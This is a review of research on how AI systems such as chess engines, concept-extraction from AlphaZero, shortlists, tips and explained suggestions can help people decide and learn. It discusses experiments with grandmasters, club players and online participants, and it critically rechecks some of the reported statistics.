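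Refusing a recommendation can also be useful. In McLaughlin and Spiess's online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow it only when they were unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than either people without help or the best algorithm alone.

When recommending a single chess move that the player may refuse, the adviser should multiply each move's gain by the chance that the player will accept it. If a strange-looking move gains 0.05 but only 40% of players accept it, recommending it gains 0.02 on average. If a more natural move gains 0.03 and 90% of players accept it, the average gain is 0.027, so it is the better recommendation.

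Club players will rarely evaluate a position more accurately than Stockfish, but they may have knowledge of their own play that the engine lacks. Someone who has lost the same kind of endgame many times has a good reason to refuse a move that leads to it, even if the engine evaluates the endgame as winning. A model based on rating alone would not account for this history, and Narayanan and colleagues expect that models of individual players would improve their method.

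## Choosing AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters can learn

An adviser whose best move is too hard to follow up can recommend an easier one, as Valuemax does. It can also teach the player the idea behind the harder move to use in later games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint October 2023) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples, and showed them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

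AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Leela is an open-source version of it. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in the program's network. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people did not already have.

### From two lines of play to a concept

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and leaves out irrelevant detail. They represent a concept in the network as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The method misses any idea that the network does not represent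 as a weighted sum of activations.

The weights come from AlphaZero's search, which explores many lines from a position and settles on one. If the chosen line is clearly better than a rejected one, some idea should distinguish the positions along the two lines. Schut and colleagues therefore look for weights v that satisfy

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t plies of the chosen and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Of all the weights that satisfy the condition, the method picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. All-zero weights would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.

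Take an invented layer with three activations and a minimum difference of 1:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 ply | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 4, −2 |
| After 2 plies | 4, 6, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 4, −2 |

The smallest suitable weights are 0, 0.25 and 0, so this concept depends only on the second activation. The real layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each. To narrow down the possible weights, they also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off a few plies later. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. When a plan works by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

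Most chess positions would yield only ideas that every strong player knows. To find more advanced ones, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, a difference that gives the stronger version an expected score of about 0.61 against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves. Play in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. Selecting positions with a large gap between the best and second-best moves would not have served this purpose, because obvious recaptures have large gaps too.

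### Can a weaker network learn it?

Many of the extracted concepts apply to only one position or do not help anyone play better. Schut and colleagues removed these by testing whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero.

They first collected prototypes, positions in which the concept's score is higher along AlphaZero's chosen line than along a rejected one at every step compared. The student was the latest snapshot from AlphaZero's training whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of these positions. It could play chess but did not yet handle this kind of position well. They trained it on a random part of the prototypes to match the finished program's move probabilities, then measured how often the two programs' top moves matched in the remaining prototypes.

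A student might improve from any lessons from a stronger player, so as a control, another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than the copy trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the concept's positions as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

The students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes seem to be good training material in general, so only part of the improvement is evidence that a student learned the particular concept. Schut and colleagues report that this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

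### Difficulty that examples can remove

Schut and colleagues use teachability only to select concepts, but it can also measure difficulty. Variation entropy, expected loss and the drop in value measure how hard a position is for a player with fixed abilities, whereas teachability measures how much easier a type of position becomes after the player has studied examples.

In the invented choice between moves A and B, B is the better recommendation as long as the club player often misses the follow-up to A. If that follow-up uses a pattern that occurs in many games, a few examples might teach the player to find it often enough to make A the better choice. If it depends on a calculation specific to that position, examples from other positions will not help, and B remains better. Before any teaching, the expected loss after A is the same in both cases.

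Teachability shares some weaknesses with other measures. It counts only whether the student prefers the teacher's move, so a nearly equal alternative scores the same as a blunder. It also needs a whole set of related positions, but a player asking for advice has just one. The result also depends on the student. Schut and colleagues recruited world-class players because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to be just beyond what such players could work out alone, and a club player might learn nothing from the same examples.

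### Is the concept new to people?

A teachable concept may already be in chess textbooks. To estimate what might be new, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered for positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, they covered 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions showed no such difference, so AlphaZero's games were not simply more varied. The search for new concepts concentrated on these two layers.

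For each concept that survived the teachability test, they then approximated its weights using a limited number of directions from each set of games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability stage, and 17 or 18 of those also passed this filter.

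This test measures what people know only indirectly, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to approximate with directions from those games. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because judging novelty from a verbal description is subjective, and their method does not produce descriptions.

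### Three phases with four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former holders of a world championship title, and the paper does not name them. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, for a total of 13.

In phase 1, the players tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero calculated. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to phase 1 or phase 3. The players never saw a name or explanation for any concept, and they weren't told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

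| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of about 9. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

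### Why the moves looked unnatural

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a normal developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This detour leaves a weakness in front of the black king, though it looks pointless. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which chess players traditionally count as 9 points for 6, and continue bringing out pieces. White is better at the end of this line, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

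In one position from the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and can later sacrifice a pawn by advancing it to b4, next to White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two in phase 3.

In a position that illustrates another concept, White's queen and rooks are lined up against the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

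All these moves break rules of thumb that usually work, such as keeping the queen, protecting the king and pressing an attack once it has started. The players had met most of the individual ideas before, including provoking a weakness, but were surprised to see them combined or used in positions where they would not have looked for them. After seeing one solution, a player still called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Models that predict human moves would probably give such moves a low probability, but that alone does not show whether a player could learn to find them.

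Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that AlphaZero trained to play the best move, while people compete against opponents with limited skill, time and energy. A grandmaster might therefore have good reason to avoid a plan that is best only under perfect play. Because the study scored agreement with AlphaZero, such a choice would count as a failure.

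### Did the players learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error must be wrong, because scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, and those results require a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so luck is still an unlikely explanation, but much more plausible than it would be with the reported error. The first player also accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions, while the other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39.

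Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the concepts. By phase 3, the players had seen a dozen or more solutions in which the right move was strange, and could have started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think elite players are less susceptible because they routinely look for unusual ideas. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions in phase 2, as one copy of the student network did, could have settled the question, but the human study didn't have one.

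Suppose half of the 22-point improvement came from a general readiness to play odd moves. A control group would then score about 36% in phase 3, compared with 47% for players who had studied the concepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 310 puzzle attempts per group, or 26 players attempting 12 puzzles each. There are too few world champions for that, so the study would have to include weaker grandmasters or masters, who might need to learn the concepts another way.

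The study also cannot show whether the teachability filter works for people. All 13 concepts the grandmasters saw had passed it, so they cannot be compared with concepts that failed. The results for individual concepts do not show this either, because a change of one puzzle in four could easily be due to chance.

The student network is probably not a close substitute for a person. It is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same structure and much of the same training, and it can go through the examples 50 times. The grandmasters saw about four examples of each concept, but could reason about them and calculate variations. Hamade and colleagues found that engines built to support Maia failed with a partner that was as strong as Maia but made different kinds of mistakes, and a similar mismatch could affect teaching. A model that predicts human moves at the player's rating might be a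 better student if it learns from examples roughly as people do.

A higher puzzle score also doesn't show what the players understood. Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They linked it to human-labelled concepts including controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these are too general to tell a player what to do. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) treats the study as evidence that the concepts were "alien, but learnable" and argues that people need new words for them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test. The model would teach a concept through examples and quizzes, and the learner would then predict whether new positions contain it. A player who had only learned to look for odd moves should do badly on this test.

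### Later work on extracting and teaching concepts

AlphaZero's code and games are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the extraction exactly, though Schut and colleagues published the puzzles. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) adapted the idea of contrasting good and bad lines to Leela. The method trains a second network to break down Leela's activations into features, separating those that two lines share from those that distinguish them. Some features seemed to correspond to protecting pieces or to threats by a rook. A simple classifier used the features to identify positions from the better line, but only 58% of the positions it picked were correct. Poupart did not test whether any network or person could learn from the features.

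Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. This fits Schut and colleagues' decision to look for unfamiliar ideas in late layers, but suggests the ideas found there will be hard to express in human terms.

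Another approach does not use the network's internal activity. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, a language model writes short programs that each check for one feature of a position, such as a dangerous passed pawn. The method keeps the features that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, it selects the features that best separate the move's continuations from those of a weaker move. The explanations are tested on positions the model has not seen, much as a student network is tested on new prototypes. The best model scored 29.6% with the method and 3.1% when it explained moves without it. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 60% of comparisons, but the margin of error includes 50%, and the players did not have to use the explanations to find a move.

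Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested whether explanations help a player play better. They gave language models a written description of an engine's plan and had the models play out 100 Lichess puzzles. At each turn, they tried up to three opponent replies and continued with the one the model handled worst, so a description that covered only the principal variation could fail. Descriptions based on the engine's best answers to several replies improved the models' play. Naming the relevant concepts, such as a fork or an unsafe king, usually helped little, because a concept alone does not specify which move to make. The researchers also tested descriptions on people, and they warn against relying on language models as substitutes for human players.

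## Naming the best move or only flagging the critical moment

An engine can help a player during a game by naming the best move, or by only warning that the current decision is critical and leaving the player to choose the move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), calling the first an action signal and the second an attention signal.

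About 300 players from 55 countries took part, ranging from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. They played full games with the best move shown at certain critical moments, with those moments flagged but no move suggested, or with no help.

| | Move named | Moment flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The critical move | Improved most | Improved less |
| Time spent on it | Short | Longer |
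| The moves that followed | More mistakes, slower decisions | Better play |
| The whole game | Better than without help | Better than without help |

The researchers' summary gives a figure only for expert players, who got more than 70% of the benefit of named moves from flags. Less experienced players gained less from flags and often needed more explicit help.

Players still did better with named moves than without help, so the later mistakes cancelled only part of the gain. For example, a named move might add 0.06 to the expected score and worse play afterwards might subtract 0.02, for a net gain of 0.04. A flag might add 0.02 at once and another 0.01 through better play afterwards, for a total of 0.03. The flag would then provide 75% of the named move's net benefit, although it helped only a third as much with the critical move. If the 70% figure refers to whole games, it could similarly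 overstate how much flags help with the critical move compared with named moves.

### What a flag tells the player

A player who sees a flag during a game knows there is a good move to find, just as a puzzle solver does. Players chose better moves at flagged moments than at the same kind of moments without help, so part of the difficulty of finding a good move in a game is not knowing when to look for one.

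The player still has to find the move. If f₀ is the chance of finding it without help and f₁ the chance with a flag, the flag provides this share of the immediate benefit of naming the move:

share = (f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that flagging a critical moment raises an expert's chance of finding the best move from 50% to 85%. Naming the move would raise it to 100%, so the flag provides 70% of the benefit of naming it. If the flag raises a beginner's chance from 20% to 30%, it provides only 12.5% of that benefit. Flags would suit stronger players in this example because a beginner who looks harder may still not see the move.

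A flag can even produce better results than a named move, because players can then choose based on what they see. In the invented example of moves A and B, club players average 0.45 if the engine names A and 0.58 if it names B. Suppose a flag instead makes them all stop and think. The half who can find the follow-up to A see it in advance, choose A and score 0.70, while the others choose B and score 0.58, for an average of 0.64. But if the others overlook B as well and play a move worth 0.40, the average drops to 0.55, which is worse than if the engine had named B.

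### Two explanations for the decline

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after a named move the "uncharted waters" effect. They argue that the advice interrupted players' train of thought and reduced their effort, which left them less prepared for what came next. Their article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, quotes a participant who said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

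The other explanation is that the named move led to a position the player did not understand. Narayanan and colleagues compared Stockfish's moves with moves chosen for their value under human play, and weaker players did badly after Stockfish's moves, perhaps for this reason. These players first saw the board after the move had been made, so they had no chance to skip the thinking that normally precedes a move. However, the researchers chose positions where they expected a large effect, so the problem may be much rarer at ordinary critical moments.

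Players decided more slowly after a named move, which counts against a lasting loss of effort, because players who had stopped trying would probably have moved quickly. The slowing fits better with players being in an unfamiliar position. It also fits a milder loss of effort, in which players skip the calculation once and have to catch up on the next move. Players also take longer when they have more time left, which may account for some of the slowing. Sunde and colleagues' estimate for tournament games implies that saving 30 seconds on the named move would add about 3 seconds to the next one.

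The decline could also be partly due to how researchers measure mistakes. A player who follows the engine's advice usually gets a better position than one who chooses alone, and Regan and Haworth found that people lose more centipawns per move when they have a large advantage. Raw centipawn losses would therefore be higher after the engine names a move, even if the players were just as careful. Converting the losses into expected score would reduce this problem.

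### What the games can separate

In the flagged games, a flag interrupted the player and revealed that the moment was critical, just as a named move does, yet play improved afterwards. Neither the interruption nor that knowledge can therefore explain the decline. Silence from the tool can't explain it either, because players could assume that nothing important was happening and relax in both kinds of game.

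It is harder to separate the effect of thinking less from the effect of an unfamiliar position. Comparing players who received the best move with players who found it after a flag would put both groups in the same position, but those who found the move probably did so because they understood it, so we would expect them to play better afterwards anyway. Comparing only players with the same rating would not remove this difference.

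A human move model could help by predicting the expected loss for a player of the participant's rating in each position after a named move. If participants lost about as much as predicted, and the predicted loss was higher than in the positions after flags, the position would be a sufficient explanation. If they lost more than predicted, something about receiving the move must have made them play worse. They may not have thought about the move, or they may have thought about it without seeing its purpose. The model's predictions cannot distinguish between these two explanations because it was trained on the play of people who mostly chose their own moves.

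### Twelve weeks with a help button

A later experiment by three of the same researchers gives more evidence that naming the best move displaces thinking. More than 200 chess-club students trained for 12 weeks against an engine adjusted to their level. In one of two randomly assigned groups, students had an extra button that revealed the best move on demand. Both groups received automatic alerts at important moments, but the alerts didn't suggest a move. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, which describes the software, students in both groups also got feedback after their move, including the best move and an explanation if they had missed it.

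INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with only the alerts improved by 64%, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. Students with the button played better during training but worse in tests without help. They used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference in skill lasted for weeks after the training ended, and that strong players overused the button too.

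Part of the difference arises because students with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing that many fewer would have lowered the 64% to about 49%. The remaining 19 of the 34 percentage points would then have other causes, such as learning less from each game.

The harm came from requests in positions that were challenging but within the student's ability. Requests for trivial moves, or for moves far beyond the student's level, made little difference. This pattern fits the explanation that requests do harm by replacing the student's own thinking, since students lose most when they skip a challenging problem they could have solved. If the main cause were that students couldn't understand the moves, requests far beyond their level should have done the most harm. However, the students chose when to ask for a move, so the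 kinds of request may differ in other ways.

The button also showed the idea behind the move and a suggested continuation. These explanations did not prevent the loss of learning, although they may have reduced it, since neither group received moves without them. The group that learned more saw the best move and its explanation only after trying to find the move. The experiment measured skill over weeks, so it does not show that thinking less about one move causes mistakes on the next few moves of the same game.

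### An experiment that would decide

Two tests with fixed positions and random assignment could separate the explanations.

To measure the effect of less thinking, researchers could choose positions in which nearly all players of a given strength find the best move, but only after some thought. Half of the participants would be told the move, and the other half would be told only that the moment is critical. Almost everyone would then reach the same position, so if the players who were told the move played worse afterward, the cause would have to be that they were told it.

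To measure the effect of the position a move leads to, researchers could choose best moves that few players find. The computer would play the engine's best move for some participants and a more natural move with nearly the same evaluation for others, and give everyone the same time to study the board. Nobody could save effort by copying advice, so any difference in later play would have to come from the positions.

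Either test would need about 2,200 follow-up moves in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the blunder rate from 5% to 7%. The number would be somewhat higher because moves by the same player are correlated. A few hundred participants could easily provide that many.

The answer would affect how engines should give advice. If players stop thinking, it might help to delay showing the move, or to flag the critical moment first so they have time to try it themselves. If the move leads them to positions they do not understand, a delay would do little, and the engine should choose an easier move or also show the follow-up moves.

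### Good advice and the gap between players

A named move can only help a player who accepts it. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested acceptance separately from the ability to play on. They showed 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon 20 positions from past games. For each position, the players chose one of four evaluations, with either White or Black ahead by either 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. Engine analysis determined the correct answer.

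The players had eight minutes to judge ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, was stronger than every participant and was right 75% of the time. The other was an unrated casual player who was right 15% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Each participant had a different adviser in each of the two rounds. About half knew which adviser they had, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely. One randomly chosen answer earned $10 if it was correct.

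Good advice should help weaker players more. Anyone who always copied the master would be right 75% of the time, whatever their own ability, and the gap would disappear. Instead, both halves of the sample improved by 9.6 percentage points:

| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the master's advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Correct after it | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Possible gain from always copying the master | 42.1 points | 33.8 points |
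| Share of that gain achieved | 23% | 28% |

Most players kept their own answers too often, but the weaker half was no more stubborn than the stronger half. When players disagreed with an adviser they knew was the master, the weaker half kept their own answers 47% of the time and the stronger half 53%. Weaker players did compromise more often, moving towards the master's answer without adopting it 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for stronger players. Only one of the four answers is correct, so a compromise is always wrong when the master is right.

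Bouacida and colleagues explain the unchanged gap partly by what each group lost by ignoring advice. If players had followed an adviser whenever the adviser was more likely to be right, the weaker players would have gained another 30.0 points and the stronger players another 22.0. This explains less than it seems to, because both groups would then have reached about 73%, so the difference between their losses is mostly the same gap of about 8 points that it is meant to explain.

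It is less clear why players kept their answers. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or attachment to an answer they had already put effort into. Scores on a questionnaire about the desire for control did not predict who kept their answers. Players were also no more likely to follow advice on the positions that the group found hardest, where they had the most reason to doubt themselves.

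The study doesn't rule out that good advice narrows the gap somewhat, because its main test could easily have missed a real effect. The test compared two ways of matching players with advisers. Players averaged 40.5% correct when the master advised the weaker half and the casual player advised the stronger half, and 38.4% when the advisers were swapped. The sample gave the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points. But under the researchers' model, even players who knew their adviser and used the advice perfectly would produce a difference of only about 5 points, half the gap in unaided accuracy.

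Players might also accept an engine's advice more readily than a human's. Bouacida and colleagues used human advisers because chess players regard engine analysis as the gold standard. The participant who "got lazy" had the opposite problem to the players in Lebanon. If a weaker player trusts the engine, a named move can make up for their lack of skill at that moment, which a flag cannot do.

An engine could try to combine the two by flagging the moment, letting the player choose a move, and only then naming its own. The player would think first, as the students with only alerts did. But the players in Lebanon also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. Bouacida and colleagues note that the effect of this order is uncertain, since people who see advice first sometimes deliberately choose a slightly different answer.

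## Shortlists, single tips and highlighted reasons outside chess

Researchers working on tasks other than chess have tried help that lies between naming a move, which makes the whole decision for the player, and only flagging the moment, which leaves the decision to them. They have given people a short list of actions to choose from, a general tip to apply over a whole game, or a suggestion with a reason that the person can check.

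### A shortlist at every step

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested shortlists in a game about fighting wildfires. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some burning. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, while the others may set fire to healthy neighbours. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the last fire is out. Early choices affect later ones, as in chess, because a burning tile the player ignores may spread the fire to a part of the forest that burns easily.

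A neural network trained on the game gives every burning tile a value, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The tile with the highest value is always on the list. Another tile joins it if

value + W ≥ highest value − ε

Here ε is a margin that controls the length of the list, and W is a small random number, usually below 0.02. Suppose four tiles have values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40. Ignoring W, a margin of 0.10 keeps the first two and a margin of 0.15 keeps the first three. A margin of 1 keeps every tile, so the player effectively gets no help, while a margin of 0 keeps little besides the network's own choice. The game fades out tiles that are not on the list, and the player cannot select them.

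The best margin depends on how well people choose from the lists, so the researchers had to find it from human games. The random number W makes this easier. Without it, a tile would suddenly appear on the list as the margin passed a certain point. With it, the probabilities of the possible lists change gradually, and Straitouri and colleagues prove that their total change is at most

(2√2 / (σ√π)) × change in ε

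where σ sets the typical size of W. In the experiment σ was 0.01, so raising the margin by 0.001 could shift these probabilities by at most 0.16 in total. People's average results must then also change gradually, and games played with one margin say something about nearby margins.

The search for the best margin first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, splits the rest in half and tests the new midpoints with more games. In one run based on results from the human study, it found the best margin within 30,000 games. That is a lot of human play for a simple game, and a new task would need its own search.

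Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten games with various margins. Margins around 0.1 gave the best results. A game's score is roughly minus the number of tiles lost. With the best margin, scores were 29.65% better than for unaided people and 2.31% better than for the network alone. If unaided players lost 40 tiles on average, players with the best lists would lose about 28 and the network alone about 29. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the network. The researchers seem to have chosen the best margin using the same games they used to measure its advantage, so the 2.31% may be slightly too high.

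Even so, people improved on a network that was much better than they were. In principle, a well-chosen margin should never do worse on average than the person or the network alone, because the range of margins includes both. But this may not hold for a particular player or situation. The system uses one margin throughout, although some decisions might need a longer list than others.

If the club player choosing between moves A and B got a shortlist at every turn, that would favour A, because the next list would probably leave out the mistakes that make A risky. A list shown only once could do harm, because the network's values assume good choices afterwards, so a short list might include A and leave out B.

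A shortlist makes a good action easier to find and limits the damage from a poor choice. The person still has to choose between actions that the AI rates as nearly equal. This choice is hard as measured by variation entropy, but its expected loss is small, so it hardly matters unless the AI's values are wrong. The list gives no reasons, so a person could follow it throughout a game without understanding why it leaves out the other actions.

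### One tip for a whole game

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, gave people a single sentence of advice for a game about managing a kitchen. The player assigns tasks to virtual workers, who have to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The workers take different numbers of steps for each task:

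| | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The best possible time is 20 steps with all three workers and 34 without the chef. The player often has to decide whether to give an idle worker a task they are slow at or keep them free for a more suitable one.

To find a useful tip, the researchers first recorded games by 183 people with the full kitchen and 172 who lost the chef partway through the experiment. They also trained a neural network to play the game close to optimally. From its play they estimated Q*(s, a), the expected result of taking action a in situation s and making the best choices from then on. They then went through the recorded games and calculated what would change if the players had followed each possible tip:

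benefit of tip ≈ average per game of Σ [Q*(s, action with tip) − Q*(s, action taken)]

The calculation used the games of the slowest quarter of players, whom a tip should help most. The researchers removed tips that rarely applied or that often contradicted the network, and shortened the rest to plain instructions. In pilot tests, people could not follow combinations of tips, even when the combinations were part of an optimal strategy.

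The experiment compared the algorithm's tip with no tip, with the tip that earlier players recommended most often, and with a tip from a simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm looked for frequent differences between human and optimal play, without accounting for how much each difference mattered.

| Source of tip | Full kitchen | Kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Main algorithm | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
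| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Simpler algorithm | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the full kitchen, 1,317 new participants played three rounds. Those given the main algorithm's tip averaged 22.5 steps in the last round, significantly fewer than any other group. Of these participants, 35% achieved the best possible time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

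The tip made a larger difference for another 1,011 participants, who played two rounds with the full kitchen and four without the chef. People with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, and 19% reached the optimum of 34, compared with less than 1% in every other group. People without a tip needed all four rounds without the chef to play as well as the algorithm's group did in the first.

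Many participants did not follow the algorithm's tip at first. They had just learned to keep the server away from cooking, and the tip was to have the server cook half the burgers. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, a 2021 preprint by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, quotes a participant who wrote, "I ignored the tip at first, but later I used the tip." More people followed the earlier players' tip, which was to have the server cook once, but people given no tip did so about as often, so most of those who followed it would have done the same anyway. Following that tip also made the best possible time unattainable.

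The algorithm's tip helped people discover parts of the optimal strategy that it did not cover. Once the server was cooking two burgers, the sous-chef had time to plate two, and participants increasingly arranged this without being told. The simpler algorithm's tip was to have the sous-chef plate twice. This is also part of the optimal strategy, but people who received that tip did worse than those who received none. Bastani and colleagues think these participants struggled to fit the tip into the rest of their play, because plating comes late and the main delay is in the cooking. A correct instruction can therefore make people perform worse when they have to work out the other steps alone.

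The kitchen algorithm has the same weakness in how it chooses tips. Narayanan and colleagues object that it assumes optimal choices after each action, whereas their method uses the value under human play. If a club player would normally choose move B, the kitchen algorithm's formula would give the tip "play A" a benefit of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, but following the tip would change the player's expected score by 0.45 − 0.58 = −0.13.

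The assumption did less harm in the kitchen game, probably because people could practise. The game has no random events, and participants who lost the chef played the same version four times, so they could learn what to do after following the tip. A chess player usually has only one attempt at an unfamiliar position.

In a follow-up with 1,496 participants, Bastani and colleagues tried to separate following the tip from using it well. They offered some participants money for following it during the first two rounds without the chef, told others that successful players had followed it, and gave a third group both incentives. In the last round, after the incentives had ended, payment raised the share following the tip by 18 percentage points compared with the tip alone, but saved only 0.4 steps. The combined incentive raised the share by 13 points and the message about successful players raised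 it by 8, but neither had a detectable effect on the number of steps.

Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that some people failed to follow the tip because they could not make it work. But the results are also close to what one would expect if the tip helped the additional followers as much as it helps an average player. The researchers calculate that the tip saves an average player about 2 steps, so an increase of 18 percentage points in followers should save about 0.36 steps on average. For the other two incentives, the expected savings are 0.26 and 0.16 steps, which could easily be too small for a study of this size to detect. Testing the explanation would require comparing how much the tip helped people who followed it only because of the incentive with how much it helped other followers.

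A tip of this kind makes one part of a good strategy easier to find, but the person still has to decide when to apply it and how to arrange everything else. For example, "Server should cook twice" leaves out which burgers the server should cook and why the server should cook at all, despite being slow at it. Some participants worked this out through practice, so a tip may be more useful for repeated tasks than for a single decision.

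### Reasons that are quick to check

Neither the shortlists nor the tips came with reasons. A reason could help a person recognise bad advice, but in many earlier experiments people accepted an AI's wrong suggestions just as often when it explained them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022).

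Five studies with a total of 731 online participants tested the idea. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggestion from a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall. The studies measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The table gives the main differences in overreliance on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and a positive number means more overreliance under the condition named first:

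| Comparison | Maze | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation and highlighted path | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation and highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation and highlighted path | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions and highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions and highlighted path | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
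| Bonus of 1 cent and bonus of 50 cents | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

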